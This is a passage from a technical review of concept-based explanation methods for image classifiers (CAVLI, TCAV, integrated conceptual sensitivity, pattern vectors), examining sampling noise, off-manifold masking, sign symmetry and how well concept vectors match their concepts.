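$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in j} \lambda_u (\xi_u - \bar\xi_u),$$

where $\xi_u$ is the original pixel value and $\bar\xi_u$ the replacement. If the two are equal, the coefficient is zero however large the weights are. LIME's default average-colour fill barely alters a clear sky or smooth snow. These are typical of the backgrounds that an analyst might suspect of being shortcuts.

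Agreement between repeated runs depends on the images and the patches. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) ran default LIME ten times on each of 100 ImageNet photographs. The rankings of the ten most important patches agreed well, with an average Kendall's W of 0.889, where 1 is perfect agreement. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) found less agreement when explaining a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. The rank correlation between runs averaged 0.43 with quickshift patches and 0.79 with SLIC patches, which CAVLI uses. With SLIC, the surrogate explained only 22% of the variation in the classifier's output. With a four-by-four grid, the rank correlation was 0.98 and the surrogate explained 51%. These figures may not apply to photographs of zebras, because documents are a hard test for superpixels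 and the study filled masked patches with black.

On photographs, SLIC performs better. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared more than 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and scoring on three ImageNet networks. They scored each explanation by hiding the least important pixels first, then the most important first, and comparing how well the prediction survived. With LIME's regression, SLIC patches scored 17.4 and a square grid scored 15.0. The choice between LIME's regression and four other scoring formulas mattered less, but the number of random copies mattered a great deal. With about 49 patches, LIME's score rose from 6.8 on 50 copies to 24.1 on 400 and 25.8 on several thousand. Without knowing how many copies Shukla and colleagues used, readers cannot tell where CAVLI's maps fall in this range.

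Sampling noise can weaken or create a correlation between CAVLI's two maps. Independent noise weakens it. If repeated runs of each map correlate at 0.79, two maps that would be identical with unlimited copies would correlate at only about 0.79. But CAVLI fits both maps to the same copies, so their noise is not independent. A few unusual copies that distort both the class output and its slope will shift both sets of coefficients in related directions, which can create a correlation that would disappear with more copies. Fitting each map to its own set of copies would remove this problem but require more computation.

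A more serious worry is that a photograph with half its patches painted over is off-manifold, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Lindl and colleagues measured this by comparing 10,000 real photographs with 50,000 masked copies, using the Fréchet inception distance. This distance compares the mean and covariance of the activations at Inception V3's last pooling layer, and it is zero if they are identical. It was 30.5 for LIME's average-colour patches and 6.7 when LaMa, a neural network that fills gaps with plausible content, replaced the patches. "Penultimate layer" usually means the last pooling layer in this network, so CAVLI would compute its sensitivities from the same activations.

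Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* how this can distort a map. Their classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but labelled the scan "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible. Masking generally pushed predictions towards "healthy". Patches with no bearing on the diagnosis can then receive positive coefficients, because restoring any patch makes the scan look more like an unmasked one and raises the tumour probability.

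Researchers have proposed several repairs, and each has its own difficulty:

- **Better patches.** *Beyond Pixels* (2024) replaces superpixels with the segments found by Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, and leaves the surrogate unchanged. This yields recognisable parts, but if there are fewer of them, CAVLI has fewer points from which to calculate its correlation.
- **Better fills.** In one photograph, Lindl and colleagues tried eight plain fills, and none ranked the band-aid as the most important patch for the class "band-aid", while LaMa did. But LaMa sometimes redrew the hidden object from pixels left at its edges, until they enlarged the mask by a few pixels. Run time also rose from about 4 to 12 seconds per image. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) adds that it is hard to separate the effect of the inpainting model from that of the classifier. Plain fills are not neutral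 either, since a ResNet50V2 assigned some blank images to a class with high confidence.
- **Corrected outputs.** Sridhar and colleagues train a small linear layer on the classifier's logits so that its predictions on masked images match those on the originals. This improved LIME's explanations of the brain scans. It would not rescue the concept map at the penultimate layer, because a linear layer on top of a linear head is still linear.

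### Correlation is a poor measure of overlap

Even if both maps were accurate, the Pearson correlation would not measure how much they overlap. Suppose a photograph has 20 superpixels, ten of them striped, and the classifier relies on only one of the striped ones. Everything the decision uses is striped, so in that sense the overlap is complete. But if each map is 1 on its relevant superpixels and 0 elsewhere, the correlation is only 0.23. If stripes fill the whole photograph evenly, the concept map is constant and the correlation is undefined. A high correlation requires the concept and the evidence to cover about the same area. The share of the decision map's positive weight that falls on concept superpixels would be closer to what "overlap" normally means, and it equals 1 in both examples.

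Chance can also produce a sizeable correlation when there are few patches. For two unrelated maps over $n$ patches, with independent and roughly normal coefficients, the correlation exceeds

$$r^* = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + n - 2}}$$

in size 5% of the time, where $t$ is the two-sided 5% point of Student's distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. For 20 patches $t$ is 2.10, so $r^*$ is 2.10/√22.4, or 0.44. It is 0.28 for 50 patches and 0.20 for 100. An analyst who tests eight unrelated concepts on one photograph with 20 patches has about a one in three chance of finding at least one correlation beyond 0.44, if the tests are independent.

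The problem is worse in real heatmaps, because neighbouring patches tend to have similar coefficients. If the 20 patches carry only as much information as ten independent ones, the threshold rises to 0.63. Averaging the CDS over a hundred photographs reduces the effect of chance, but CAVLI is meant to explain single photographs.

Half of these chance correlations are negative, and multiplying by the sensitivity can make them positive. The earlier example of a correlation of −0.60 and a sensitivity of −0.5, which gave a CDS of +0.30, is one instance of a general symmetry. If the concept vector $v$ is replaced with $-v$, the sensitivity of every copy changes sign. The concept map and the correlation then change sign too, and so does the sensitivity of the original photograph. The two changes cancel in the product:

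$$\mathrm{CDS}(-v) = (-\gamma)\,(-S) = \gamma S = \mathrm{CDS}(v).$$

A concept and its opposite receive the same score in any network or layer. If an analyst learns a gender vector by separating pictures of women and men, swapping the two sets reverses the vector, so "female" and "male" have identical scores. Reporting the correlation and the sensitivity separately would at least show whether a step towards the concept raises or lowers the class output.

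### From overlap to dependence

Even if the concept map marks the concept, the decision map marks the evidence, and the two cover the same patches, the decision may not depend on the concept, as Shukla accepts in the thesis. In Shukla's example, a photograph of a face, skin colour and smiling occupy much the same region, so the CDS may be high for both although only one of them affects the decision. Shukla places CAVLI on the lowest rung of Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which concerns association, below intervention and counterfactuals.

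This concession is hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter, which presents CAVLI as a form of counterfactual reasoning because it blurs patches and observes how the prediction changes. Blurring intervenes on everything in the patch. Blurring the mouth, for example, removes the smile, the skin colour, the lipstick and any beard at once. The decision map can therefore support a causal claim about the mouth region, but attributing the effect to "smiling" relies only on location. An intervention on the concept would change the smile but not the skin colour.

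The sensitivity may separate concepts that the overlap cannot. If the class output barely responds to a step along the skin-colour vector, the CDS for skin colour will be low despite the overlap. But CAVLI would then rank the two concepts in the same order without the maps. The maps therefore contribute least when two candidate concepts share a region, which is the problem with LIME that concept vectors were meant to solve.

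A decision can also depend on a concept without overlap, because some concepts have no location. Shukla's chapter raises the possibility that a smile classifier relies on confounding cues such as lighting. A crude classifier whose output rises in proportion to the photograph's average brightness would depend only on lighting. LIME's average-colour fill leaves the average brightness unchanged, so every masked copy would receive the same output as the original and the decision map would be zero everywhere. With a black fill, the map would highlight bright patches instead, and an analyst might conclude that the classifier relies on foreheads and white shirts. Blur, camera type and "indoor" (one of the concepts in the zebra experiment) cause similar problems because they leave traces across the whole image.

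The thesis describes other limits. The analyst has to choose the concepts in advance, and CAVLI cannot discover new ones or determine which concepts matter for a given image. The results also depend on the quality of the segmentation and on the example pictures, which reflect someone's idea of the concept.

### The maps as a screen for shortcuts

CAVLI is easier to defend if its scores are treated as reasons to investigate rather than as proof. If a photograph of a cow scores high for grassland, the analyst can follow up by testing the classifier on cows on a beach. People can spot grass on a decision map without help, as the students did with the snow behind the wolves, but nobody can inspect the maps for 50,000 photographs. Ranking the photographs by their apparent reliance on a suspect concept could show people which to inspect first. For this purpose, the score only needs to be right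 more often than chance, by enough to justify the effort.

In a screen, a false alarm leads to one extra follow-up experiment, but a missed shortcut may never be tested, so misses are the more important weakness. The study by Telnoff and colleagues suggests that misses are common with SLIC patches, at least on documents. Many documents in their collection carry identification codes that give away the class. Other researchers had covered up these codes and found that accuracy fell substantially, which confirmed that classifiers exploit them.

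Telnoff and colleagues compared two versions of LIME on 60 documents, one using SLIC and the other using boxes drawn around the text. The version with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region in 15 documents. SLIC placed the code among the top five patches in only five of those 15. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39, and in one case it was 71st. The code is small, and SLIC merged it with the blank paper around it. The classifier may not have relied on the code in all 15 documents, since the evidence that it did comes from another LIME explanation. Still, a decision map that ranks the shortcut 39th can't overlap much with an accurate concept map of it.

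SLIC may well segment a large area, such as the grass behind a cow, better than a line of small print. Researchers could test this by training classifiers with known shortcuts of different sizes, alongside matched classifiers without them, and counting how often the CDS flags each. Until someone does so, a high CDS is a reasonable prompt to test a classifier further, but a low one is not a good reason to stop looking for shortcuts.

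## What a gradient along a concept vector measures

CAVLI and TCAV both start from conceptual sensitivity, the slope of a class output along a concept vector. It is tempting to read this slope as the concept's importance, but "importance" could mean the answer to any of three questions:

1. Does the layer encode the concept?
2. Would a small step along the concept vector change the class output?
3. How much did the concept contribute to this prediction?

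The accuracy of the concept vector's linear classifier shows how well the layer's activations separate examples of the concept from other examples. The sensitivity shows how the network's output would respond to a small change along the vector. Someone who asks why a network labelled a photograph a zebra usually wants to know whether the concept contributed to that label, which a slope at a single point can't show. Schnoor and colleagues take the sensitivity to show whether the network uses the concept, but this leaves open whether "uses" refers to how the network would respond to a small change or to what it did with this photograph.

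A concept's sensitivity and its contribution can differ even in a linear model. Suppose the zebra logit is twice the amount of stripes in a picture plus the amount of grass. A photograph of a brown horse in a meadow has 0 units of stripes and 3 of grass. The sensitivity is 2 for stripes and 1 for grass, but stripes contribute 0 to the logit and grass contributes 3. Multiplying each sensitivity by the amount present gives the correct contributions here. *ConceptM³oE* (2026) applies this method, known as gradient × input, to a model that classifies tissue samples.

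### Saturation

Gradient × input underestimates a concept's effect when the output levels off. Suppose a network with two classes has a logit of 0 for a picture without stripes, and each unit of stripes adds 1 to the logit. With four units of stripes, the logit is 4 and the probability has risen from 0.50 to 0.98. But the slope of the probability there is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.018, because the probability is already close to 1. Multiplying this slope by the four units gives 0.07, although the stripes raised the probability by 0.48.

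Differentiating the logit, as Kim and colleagues do, avoids this problem because the logit's slope is 1 throughout, but the layers between the concept vector and the logit can also level off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) illustrates this with a function whose value rises by 0.993 between a reference point and the input, although its slope at the input is only 0.034. In networks built from ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold, the slope can be exactly zero. If the logit rises by 4 as stripes go from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, a picture with two units of stripes has a sensitivity of zero, even though stripes raised its logit by 4. TCAV counts only positive sensitivities, so it treats this picture the same as one in which stripes lowered the zebra score.

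A large slope can mislead too. Schrouff and colleagues point out that high sensitivity shows the gradient is aligned with the concept vector, but moving towards the concept might raise the prediction from 0.1 to 0.9 or only from 0.9 to 0.92.

### Counting signs

TCAV also discards the size of each slope. If 100 zebra photographs all have a sensitivity of 2 to stripes and 0.002 to grass, both concepts score 1. *Visual-TCAV* gives the example of a golf ball, where "grass" and "dimples" could have the same TCAV score even if one contributed far more to the prediction. Kim and colleagues mentioned that one could instead use a metric based on magnitudes.

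The effect is most extreme with the linear heads that Aslam and colleagues studied, where a meaningless vector scores either 0 or 1 by chance. An irrelevant concept should score about 0.5, but in experiments by Schrouff and colleagues it typically scored 0 or 1, and the score could flip from one to the other when they refitted the vector on resampled pictures. The next section discusses a smoother count, proposed by Schnoor and colleagues, that gives near-zero sensitivities about half a vote.

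Sign counts can still be informative. *Probing the Probes* (2025) computed TCAV scores for the concept "dog" across all 1,000 ImageNet classes on a ResNet50. The dog breeds had clearly positive scores, and most other classes were close to 0.5. This is good evidence that TCAV can pick out the classes most closely related to a concept, but weaker evidence that it can rank several concepts by how much they matter to one class.

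### Two tests with known answers

Schrouff and colleagues tested TCAV on a network that ignores a concept. Their images showed red or green bars, either horizontal or vertical, on a noisy black background. They trained a small three-layer network to recognise the bars' orientation, which it did correctly on every test image. Changing a bar's colour altered the predicted probability by only 0.0011 on average, so the network hardly used colour.

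Linear classifiers still separated red from green perfectly at all three layers. The network therefore encoded colour without using it, but TCAV did not show this. Its colour scores were statistically significant in two of the three layers, although the colour sensitivities were smaller than those for orientation. Colour appeared to count towards one orientation in the first two layers and against it in the third.

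In the other test, the training data made the concept evidence against the class. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, trained AlexNet, an early deep network, on photographs of dogs and cats with the matching word written on each, so no picture of a dog had the caption "cat". They measured the derivative of the class "dog" along the "cat" caption vector, using dog and cat photographs with both captions. The derivative was positive for every picture, which suggests that writing "cat" on a photograph makes the network more likely to call it a dog.

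The network may have ignored the captions, in which case the missing combination would prove little. To check this, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili retrained a copy of the network's later layers to detect the caption, then compared its output with the original network's on the same pictures. The result was 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means that the caption and the class exclude each other. Captions and animals were mixed in this test set, so the network seems to have treated the "cat" caption as evidence against "dog". But the experiment covers one concept in one network, and the fault may lie partly in the concept vector, which they learned from captions written over photographs with scrambled pixels. Those images look nothing like the test pictures.

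*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) finds inconsistent signs in ordinary photographs as well. It computes the derivative separately for different regions of an image. In one photograph of a dalmatian, the spotted regions had positive derivatives for the concept "dotted". In another, at the same layer, some spotted regions had negative derivatives. Nobody knows the correct signs for these photographs, so they are weaker evidence than the bars.

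### Adding up the slope along a path

Schrouff and colleagues address saturation by replacing the single slope with an average. They borrow from integrated gradients, a 2017 method that scores pixels by moving from a reference image, the baseline, to the real one and averaging the gradient along the way. Their integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) does this in activation space. With $a = f(x)$ for the image's activations, $a'$ for the baseline's and $p_k$ for the probability of class $k$,

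$$\mathrm{ICS}_{C,k}(x) = \big[(a-a')\cdot v\big] \int_0^1 \nabla p_k\big(a' + t(a-a')\big)\cdot v \;\, dt .$$

The first factor is the distance between the image and the baseline along the concept vector, and the integral is the average slope along the vector between the two. In the saturation example, the distance is 4 and the average slope is 0.12, so the ICS is 0.48, which is exactly how much stripes raised the probability. Computing the ICS takes 50 to 100 gradients per image instead of one.

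At the last layer, the logit has the same slope for every photograph, so the ordinary sensitivity is the same for all of them. ICS still varies, because it also depends on each photograph's distance from the baseline. In three zebra photographs hand-picked by Schrouff and colleagues, the stripes score rose and the "horse" score fell as the zebra filled more of the frame.

The result depends on the baseline, which is meant to represent the absence of information. Black and white images are common choices, but the bars network gave a black image a 62% probability of being vertical and a white one 100%. Another option is a point where the network is undecided. Schrouff and colleagues also propose subtracting the concept itself, with $a' = a - \lambda v$ for some step size $\lambda$. The path then runs straight along the concept vector, and the integral reduces to a difference between two predictions:

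$$\mathrm{ICS}_{C,k}(x) = p_k(a) - p_k(a-\lambda v).$$

This is the drop in probability when the concept vector is subtracted, so it is easy to understand and takes little compute. However, someone has to choose $\lambda$, and Schrouff and colleagues warn that a small value makes every concept look irrelevant, while a large one can make every direction look relevant.

The ICS results for the bars were correct. For the network trained on orientation, colour scores were close to zero, while orientation scores were about +50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones.

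The harder test used BAM, a set of 90,000 training images made by pasting objects such as dogs and backpacks onto scenes such as bedrooms. One network learned to name the object and another the scene, so each concept was relevant to one network and irrelevant to the other. Schrouff and colleagues took each concept's score for its own class in the relevant network and subtracted its highest score for any class in the other network. For TCAV, the ideal contrast is 0.5, because a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5. For ICS, they considered larger contrasts better. The table shows the range of median contrasts across three objects and three scenes on ResNet50.

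| Layer | TCAV (ideal 0.5) | ICS, concept subtracted | ICS, black image | ICS, undecided point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv3 (earliest) | 0.04 to 0.55 | −0.03 to 0.25 | not reported | not reported |
| conv4 | 0.37 to 0.70 | 0.06 to 0.53 | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.00 |
| conv5 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.75 | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Last | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.73 to 0.92 | 0.15 to 0.21 | 0.03 to 0.06 |

ICS is clearly better than TCAV at the last layer. Its contrasts are high for all six concepts and vary little when the vectors are refitted, while most of TCAV's 95% intervals run from about 0 to 1. At conv3, five of the six ICS intervals include zero, so the method barely separates relevant concepts from irrelevant ones. TCAV is close to its ideal at conv4 on average, though its intervals there are wide. The high ICS contrasts also depend on a baseline made by subtracting the concept with $\lambda =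 100$. Using a black image as the baseline shrinks the last-layer contrasts to about a quarter of their size, and using the undecided point shrinks them further. ICS seems to be an improvement in late layers, but its numbers mean little without the baseline.

The user study described earlier, in which scores for individual pictures helped people predict the network's answers, used ICS. The benefit came mainly from pictures that the network classified correctly, where participants' accuracy was 66% without explanations and 84% with both class-wide and individual scores. On misclassified pictures, their accuracy was 68% and 74%. That difference was not statistically significant, but there were only 11 such pictures, so the study could have missed a real benefit. Still, explaining mistakes is one of the main reasons to want these scores. Participants also wondered whether the list of concepts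 was complete, and whether a zero for every listed concept meant that the network would reject the class. The study did not compare ICS with the raw sensitivity, so it cannot show that the benefit came from integration.

### What the last-layer formula implies

For a network with two classes, Schrouff and colleagues derive a short formula for ICS at the last layer, where $p(a) = \sigma(w\cdot a + b)$ and $\sigma$ is the function that turns a logit into a probability. They take the nearest undecided point as the baseline. If the image's logit is $z$, this point is

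$$a' = a - z\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2},$$

so the distance along the concept vector is $z\,(w\cdot v)/\lVert w\rVert^2$. The logit grows steadily from 0 to $z$ along the path, and the average slope along $v$ is therefore

$$(w\cdot v)\int_0^1 \sigma'(tz)\,dt = (w\cdot v)\,\frac{\sigma(z)-0.5}{z}.$$

Multiplying the two cancels $z$ and leaves

$$\mathrm{ICS}_C(x) = \left(\frac{w\cdot v}{\lVert w\rVert}\right)^{2}\big(\sigma(z)-0.5\big) = \cos^2\theta\,\big(\sigma(z)-0.5\big),$$

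where $\theta$ is the angle between the concept vector and the class's weight vector. Unlike the raw sensitivity, this does not depend on the length of $w$.

Because the cosine is squared, the ICS doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the class output. For a photograph with a zebra probability of 0.98, a concept vector at 60° to the weights has a cosine of 0.5 and an ICS of 0.25 × 0.48, or 0.12. The opposite vector, at 120°, has a cosine of −0.5 and the same ICS, so it appears to support the prediction even though it lowers the zebra output. Every concept has a positive score if the probability is above one half and a negative score if it is below.

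The formula also ranks concepts in the same order for every photograph, because the angle does not depend on the image. Only the overall size of the scores and their common sign change. With this baseline at this layer, ICS is therefore not really a local explanation, because it can't show that stripes mattered more in one photograph and the horse shape more in another.

Part of this also holds for layers other than the last. For any fixed baseline, reversing $v$ changes the sign of both factors in the general formula, so the product stays the same, as it does for CAVLI's CDS. This makes some sense if the score describes a whole axis, such as "no stripes" to "stripes", because the absence of a concept can also be evidence. But an analyst who reads a positive score as "the stripes helped" may be wrong, because the absence of stripes may have helped instead.

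Subtracting the concept avoids the symmetry, because reversing the vector also changes the baseline. If subtracting the vector lowers the logit from 4 to 2, the ICS is 0.98 − 0.88 = 0.10. Subtracting the reversed vector raises the logit from 4 to 6, and the ICS is about −0.02.

Schrouff and colleagues note that squaring also exaggerates errors in the concept vector. If a poor set of example pictures reduces the cosine from 0.5 to 0.1, the score falls from 0.12 to about 0.005.

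ICS also lacks completeness, the property that all the scores add up to the change in the output, so its scores are not shares of a prediction. Integrated gradients has this property, but each ICS score covers only the part of the change along one vector. If "striped" and "zigzagged" both had a cosine of 0.9 with the zebra weights, each would score 0.39, for a total of 0.78, even though the output rose by only 0.48. The sum would be correct for a full set of perpendicular vectors, but Kim and colleagues observe that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have vectors that are far from perpendicular.

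### Concept importance as attribution

ICS is one instance of a more general approach. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) write an image's activations as a weighted sum of concept vectors, $a \approx \sum_i u_i v_i$, where $u_i$ is the amount of concept $i$ in the image. The head is then a function of these amounts, so any attribution method (a method for scoring a model's inputs) can score concepts the same way it scores pixels. TCAV's derivative is the simplest choice. Others include gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion, which sets one amount to zero and records the change in the output.

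At the penultimate layer, the logit is linear in the amounts, and concept $i$ contributes $u_i\,(v_i\cdot w)$, its amount times its slope. Suppose an image contains 0.1 units of one concept, with a slope of 5, and 3 units of another, with a slope of 1. The contributions are 0.5 and 3, so ranking by slope puts the concepts in the wrong order. Fel and colleagues prove that, at this layer, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE (a method based on random masks) all rank concepts so that removing them in order lowers the logit as fast as possible. The theorem supports multiplying the slope by the amount present, but it does not extend to earlier layers, and it defines removal as setting an amount to zero.

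*Visual-TCAV* keeps the user's own concepts and shows where they appear. A convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some pattern occurs. The method first works out how strongly each feature map responds to the concept. It then combines the maps into a concept map, using the activations without any class gradient. This comes closer to marking where the network recognises a concept than CAVLI's concept map, which is fitted to a slope. Finally, it computes integrated gradients of the class logit from all-zero feature maps to the real ones, and adds up the parts that coincide with the concept:

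$$A_{C,k}(x) = \sum_r M_r \sum_i q_i\, G_{ir} .$$

Here $G_{ir}$ is the rescaled positive attribution of feature map $i$ at position $r$, $q_i$ measures how closely that map is associated with the concept, and $M_r$ is the brightness of the concept map at that position. Both $q_i$ and $M_r$ lie between 0 and 1.

In the experiment with tagged cucumbers, taxis and zebras, TCAV had missed differences in how much the networks relied on the objects. Four of the five networks could recognise the objects almost equally well, with 95% to 97% accuracy on pictures without tags, and TCAV measured only this shared sensitivity. The new attributions followed the differences much better. For example, the attribution of "cucumber" closely tracked accuracy on wrongly tagged cucumbers. This is encouraging, but accuracy is only an approximate guide to the true contributions, and the networks were small.

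The same experiment exposes a limitation of *Visual-TCAV*, which keeps only positive attributions for networks with several classes and so can't report that a tag counts against a class. The network trained entirely on tagged pictures labelled anything without a "C" or "T" tag as a zebra, so its evidence for "zebra" was the absence of the other tags. Negative contributions can be useful. When a ResNet50 mistook an indigo bunting for a goldfinch, *CE-FAM* (2025) found that "yellow" made a large negative contribution to the class "indigo bunting". *Visual-TCAV* also requires users to collect example pictures for every concept, whereas *ConEx* (2026) discovers concepts for each class automatically.

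*FaCT* (2025) compares several importance measures on the same concepts. It uses networks whose logits can be traced back to individual concepts, and removes the concepts in order of importance. On ResNet-50, ranking concepts by their traced contributions made the logit and the accuracy fall faster than ranking them by gradient or by Sobol indices, which measure how much of the output's variation is due to each concept. The comparison put the Sobol indices at a disadvantage, because they were estimated from only 4 sampling designs instead of the usual 32. Using more was impractical with 8,192 to 16,384 concepts, since even 4 designs took more than 32,000 runs of the network per image.

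Even a perfect contribution score would not show how the output would change without the concept. Suppose a zebra logit is $4\min(1, s+m)$, where $s$ is the amount of stripes and $m$ the amount of mane, and a photograph has one unit of each. The logit is 4, and its slope is zero for both concepts. Integrated gradients from an empty baseline assigns 2 to each, because the logit rises only over the first half of the path. Yet removing either concept alone leaves the logit at 4, because the other is enough. The choice of baseline therefore changes what the score measures as well as its value. An empty baseline divides the logit between the concepts, while a baseline that removes only one concept tests whether that concept was necessary.

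Each concept's Shapley value, which is the average of what it adds over every order in which the concepts could be added, is also 2. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies this calculation to TCAV's concept vectors. Canizales and colleagues instead search for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes the network's behaviour. In the zebra example, the only such set is stripes and mane together, which neither the gradient nor testing one concept at a time would reveal.

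All these scores depend on the assumption that moving along $v$ changes only the concept. Schrouff and colleagues cast doubt on this by moving an image's activations along the concept vector until the concept classifier's output flipped, then searching for an input image that would produce the new activations. They found one that looked identical to the original, and the network's prediction had not changed.

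## Does the concept vector point at the concept?

Conceptual sensitivity is informative about a concept only if the presence of the concept moves activations along the concept vector. TCAV trains a linear classifier to find the direction that best separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that this direction can differ from the one in which the concept moves activations, even when the separation is perfect.

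### Separating vectors and pattern vectors

Take a layer with two activations. Adding the concept to a picture moves its activations by (1, 0). The pictures also differ in something unrelated, such as lighting, which moves activations along (1, 1). Pahde and colleagues call any such unrelated variation a distractor. Four pictures are enough to show the problem:

| Concept | Lighting | Activations | First minus second |
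|---|---|---|---|
| absent | dark | (−1, −1) | 0 |
| absent | bright | (1, 1) | 0 |
| present | dark | (0, −1) | 1 |
| present | bright | (2, 1) | 1 |

No threshold on the first activation separates the two groups, because the bright picture without the concept has a higher value than the dark picture with it. Subtracting the second activation cancels the lighting and separates the groups perfectly, so the best separating vector is (1, −1)/√2. Its second entry only removes the lighting, since the concept does not affect the second activation.

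Now suppose the class logit equals the second activation. Adding the concept never changes this logit, so the model ignores the concept. But the gradient is (0, 1), so the sensitivity is (0, 1) · (1, −1)/√2, or −0.71, for every image. The TCAV score is therefore 0, which an analyst would take as strong evidence that the concept counts against the class. The usual check on a concept vector is the accuracy of its classifier, which is 100% here and so doesn't reveal the problem.

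The repair is to turn the regression round. Instead of predicting the concept label $t$ from the activations $a$, Pahde and colleagues predict each activation from the label:

$$v_{\text{pat}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)} .$$

With yes-or-no labels, this pattern vector points from the mean of the pictures without the concept to the mean of the pictures with it. In the table the means are (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the pattern vector is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is zero, as it should be.

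Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, set out when the two kinds of vector agree. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classic method for separating two groups, gives

$$v_{\text{sep}} \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_C - \mu_R),$$

where $\mu_C$ and $\mu_R$ are the mean activations of the concept pictures and the random pictures, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the groups. The pattern vector is the same expression without $\Sigma^{-1}$. They coincide if the activations vary equally in every direction, and they drift apart as a distractor comes to dominate. If each activation in the example also had independent noise with the same variance as the lighting, the separating vector would be (0.89, −0.45) and the false sensitivity −0.45 instead of −0.71.

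How much a separating vector differs from the pattern vector depends on the number of examples and on settings that papers often leave out. This may explain why Wenkmann and Garreau found that different fitting methods give very similar vectors, while Pahde and colleagues found large differences. Schmalwasser and colleagues use 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones, but the last convolutional layer of a ResNet50 has 100,352 activations. 120 pictures are too few to estimate the covariance of so many activations, so a classifier has little chance to learn which distractors to cancel. In ridge regression, the direction of the weights also approaches the pattern vector as the regularisation penalty grows.

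### How much the repair helps

Measuring the error in a concept vector requires knowing the true direction. Pahde and colleagues obtained it by making pairs of images with and without a concept and subtracting their activations. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and swapped body parts on computer-generated birds. The pattern vector was closer to the true direction than the separating vector was in all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16 and on all three datasets. The separating vector was better at telling images with the concept from images without it, which is what it is trained to do.

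They used the artificial birds to test the effect on TCAV. Each of ten classes had exactly one defining part, such as a wing or a beak, and all other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. They scored each vector by how far its TCAV score was from the neutral value of 0.5. On VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern vectors reached the maximum distance, also 0.5, while separating vectors from four kinds of linear classifier scored lower. On ResNet18, every method reached the maximum.

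That experiment covers only concepts the network needs, so it shows that pattern vectors miss fewer of them, but not whether they avoid false alarms such as the −0.71 above. Measuring distance from 0.5 also counts a score of 0 as a success, although a defining part should raise the model's output for its class. Pahde and colleagues tested for false alarms with a two-dimensional simulation of a model that ignores the concept. The pattern vector gave a sensitivity of zero for every distractor direction, while the separating vector's sensitivity changed with the direction.

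In another experiment, Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned networks that had learned to rely on the timestamps, penalizing the slope of the output along the timestamp vector. If the vector is right, the network should stop using timestamps. They then used an attribution method to estimate what fraction of the evidence for a prediction lay on the timestamp. On VGG16, this fraction was 0.62 before correction, 0.54 to 0.60 after correction with separating vectors, and 0.26 with the pattern vector. The improvement depended heavily on the architecture, and the pattern vector lowered the fraction by only 0.02 on ResNet18 and 0.03 on EfficientNet-B0.

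Separating vectors are still better for detecting whether a concept is present. In the table, the first activation minus the second gives the exact amount of the concept, while the component along the pattern vector mixes the concept with the lighting.

### The example pictures define the concept

The pattern vector cancels the lighting only because the two groups have the same average lighting. Suppose the concept pictures are brighter by 0.5 on average. The difference of means becomes (1, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5). When this vector is scaled to unit length, the model that ignores the concept has a sensitivity of 0.32 to it, and its TCAV score is now 1. The separating vector still gives a sensitivity of −0.71, so the two methods give effects of opposite sign, and both are wrong.

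Real example pictures with and without a concept nearly always differ in other ways too. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues used two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, to learn two sets of vectors for the same 32 concepts in the same network, a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. Both sets detected their concepts well. Given one picture with the concept and one without, the ADE20k vectors ranked the picture with the concept higher 92% of the time on average, and the Pascal vectors did so 88% of the time. But the average cosine between the two vectors for a concept was below 0.1, so they were almost perpendicular. The cosine was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock".

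Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the contents of the collections are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. They recommend choosing example pictures that resemble the network's training data. The low cosines mean that a label such as "rock" is a poor guide to what a vector contains. They don't prove that the two vectors would give different TCAV scores, since vectors can differ in directions that the class output ignores.

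A concept vector also depends on which pictures serve as examples without the concept. *Explaining Explainability* uses concepts that dermatologists look for to examine a ResNet50 that detects melanoma. The concept classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate when the contrast was random skin pictures, and 60% to 75% accurate when it was pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. Classifiers for possible confounders, such as rulers and dark corners, reached 80% to 90%. An analyst could therefore get good vectors for the confounders but poor ones for the medical concepts.

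### Entangled concepts

Sometimes the network's own training data link two concepts. *Explaining Explainability* studies this with Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured, textured shapes. Every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely in one version, while only triangles could be red in another. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" were more similar in the second version, and "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the label depends only on stripes and shape.

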